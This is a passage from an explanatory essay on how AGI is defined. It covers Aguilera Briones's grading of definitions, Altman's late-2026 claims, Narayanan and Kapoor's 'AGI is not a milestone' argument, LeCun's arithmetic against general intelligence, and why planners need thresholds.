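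Aguilera Briones also grades how well each kind of definition would settle public disputes, using criteria such as whether competent people would agree on a test's result and whether the threshold stays the same over time. Task performance gets the lowest grade on four of his five criteria, mainly because whoever claims that AGI has arrived can choose the tasks. Task performance is also the only kind of definition that supports the claim. Even a reader who distrusts the grades can still ask who chose the tasks in any announcement of AGI, and whether they did so before or after seeing the results.

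A defender of the claim could say that the stricter definitions use the wrong criteria, because if a machine does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it shouldn't matter how it handles odd puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this argument has force, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another. People should make that argument openly instead of presenting their choice of definition as a discovery about the machine.

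His evidence predates Astra. The row on efficient learning is the most out of date, because Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, though ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI. The economic row would stay undecided without better evidence about whole jobs. An updated table would probably contain fewer firm noes but still show no agreement.

### Statements after September

In late 2026 Altman made larger claims about AI's intelligence. At an event in Abu Dhabi in early November, he said that AI had mostly not been as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year but was now mostly smarter than them, according to 24 Kanal's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. In a speech on 1 December, he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's report of the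 speech, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), does not mention AGI.

These statements fit Altman's earlier remark that people at OpenAI talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" more than about whether they have reached AGI. They are no easier to test, because "smarter than our smartest scientists" might refer to solving set problems or to deciding which problems are worth solving. Taken literally, they describe a level above the best human minds, well beyond AGI, and Altman made them within months of calling the AGI threshold irrelevant.

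### Should people stop using the term?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in "AGI is not a milestone" (2025) that nobody should wait for AGI, however they define it, because its arrival wouldn't suddenly change AI's effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was visible to everyone present and immediately changed what governments could do. A capable AI system affects the economy only as firms find uses for it and reorganise their work, which takes years or decades. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives a business or a government no reason to do anything differently the next day.

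Events after Brockman's announcement fit this argument well. Siegler said at the time that nothing would change overnight, and that his computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport.

That same week, a threshold for one dangerous ability had more practical effect than the supposed arrival of AGI, which led mostly to headlines. OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release for extra safety tests, and it limited Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

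Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has a different objection. He denies that human intelligence is general, so "human-level general intelligence" makes no sense to him. He argues that people think their intelligence is general because they can't imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve.

He supports this by comparing the number of possible visual tasks with the number of possible brains. Suppose an eye sends the brain two signals, each either on or off. There are four possible combinations, and a visual task is a rule that assigns yes or no to each of them, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. With ten signals there are 1,024 combinations and 2^1,024 tasks, a number with 309 digits. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which gives 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, there are at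 most about 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, which is practically zero compared with the number of tasks. Human brains can therefore perform almost none of the possible visual tasks.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are random lists of yes and no with no pattern to find. Nobody wants to solve them, and Legg and Hutter's formula would give them almost no weight. Hassabis has replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite mind has to specialise to some extent, but it can still learn a vast range of things. LeCun's argument does show that "general" has to mean general over some range of tasks, and that the human range isn't the only possible one. People therefore have reason to state the range they mean, but they can keep using the term.

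The best reply to all these objections is that planning needs thresholds. A law has to say which systems it covers, and a government can't prepare for mass unemployment by tracking a trend without deciding at what points to act. Aguilera Briones adds that different purposes need different kinds of threshold. Courts and contracts need a clear yes or no. A threshold that triggers safety measures can allow some false alarms, because acting too late may be worse than acting too early. Forecasters need a threshold they can connect to measurable trends.

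This is a good reply to someone who rejects all thresholds, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of it. Planners need a threshold, but it doesn't have to be AGI. A government worried about wages could track the share of whole jobs that machines can do for less than a worker's pay, and prepare when it reaches 10%, long before it reaches "most". A safety regulator might care more about whether a system can teach itself a dangerous skill that its developers never tested. These two thresholds could be crossed years apart, and calling both AGI would make it harder to tell which one a system had crossed.
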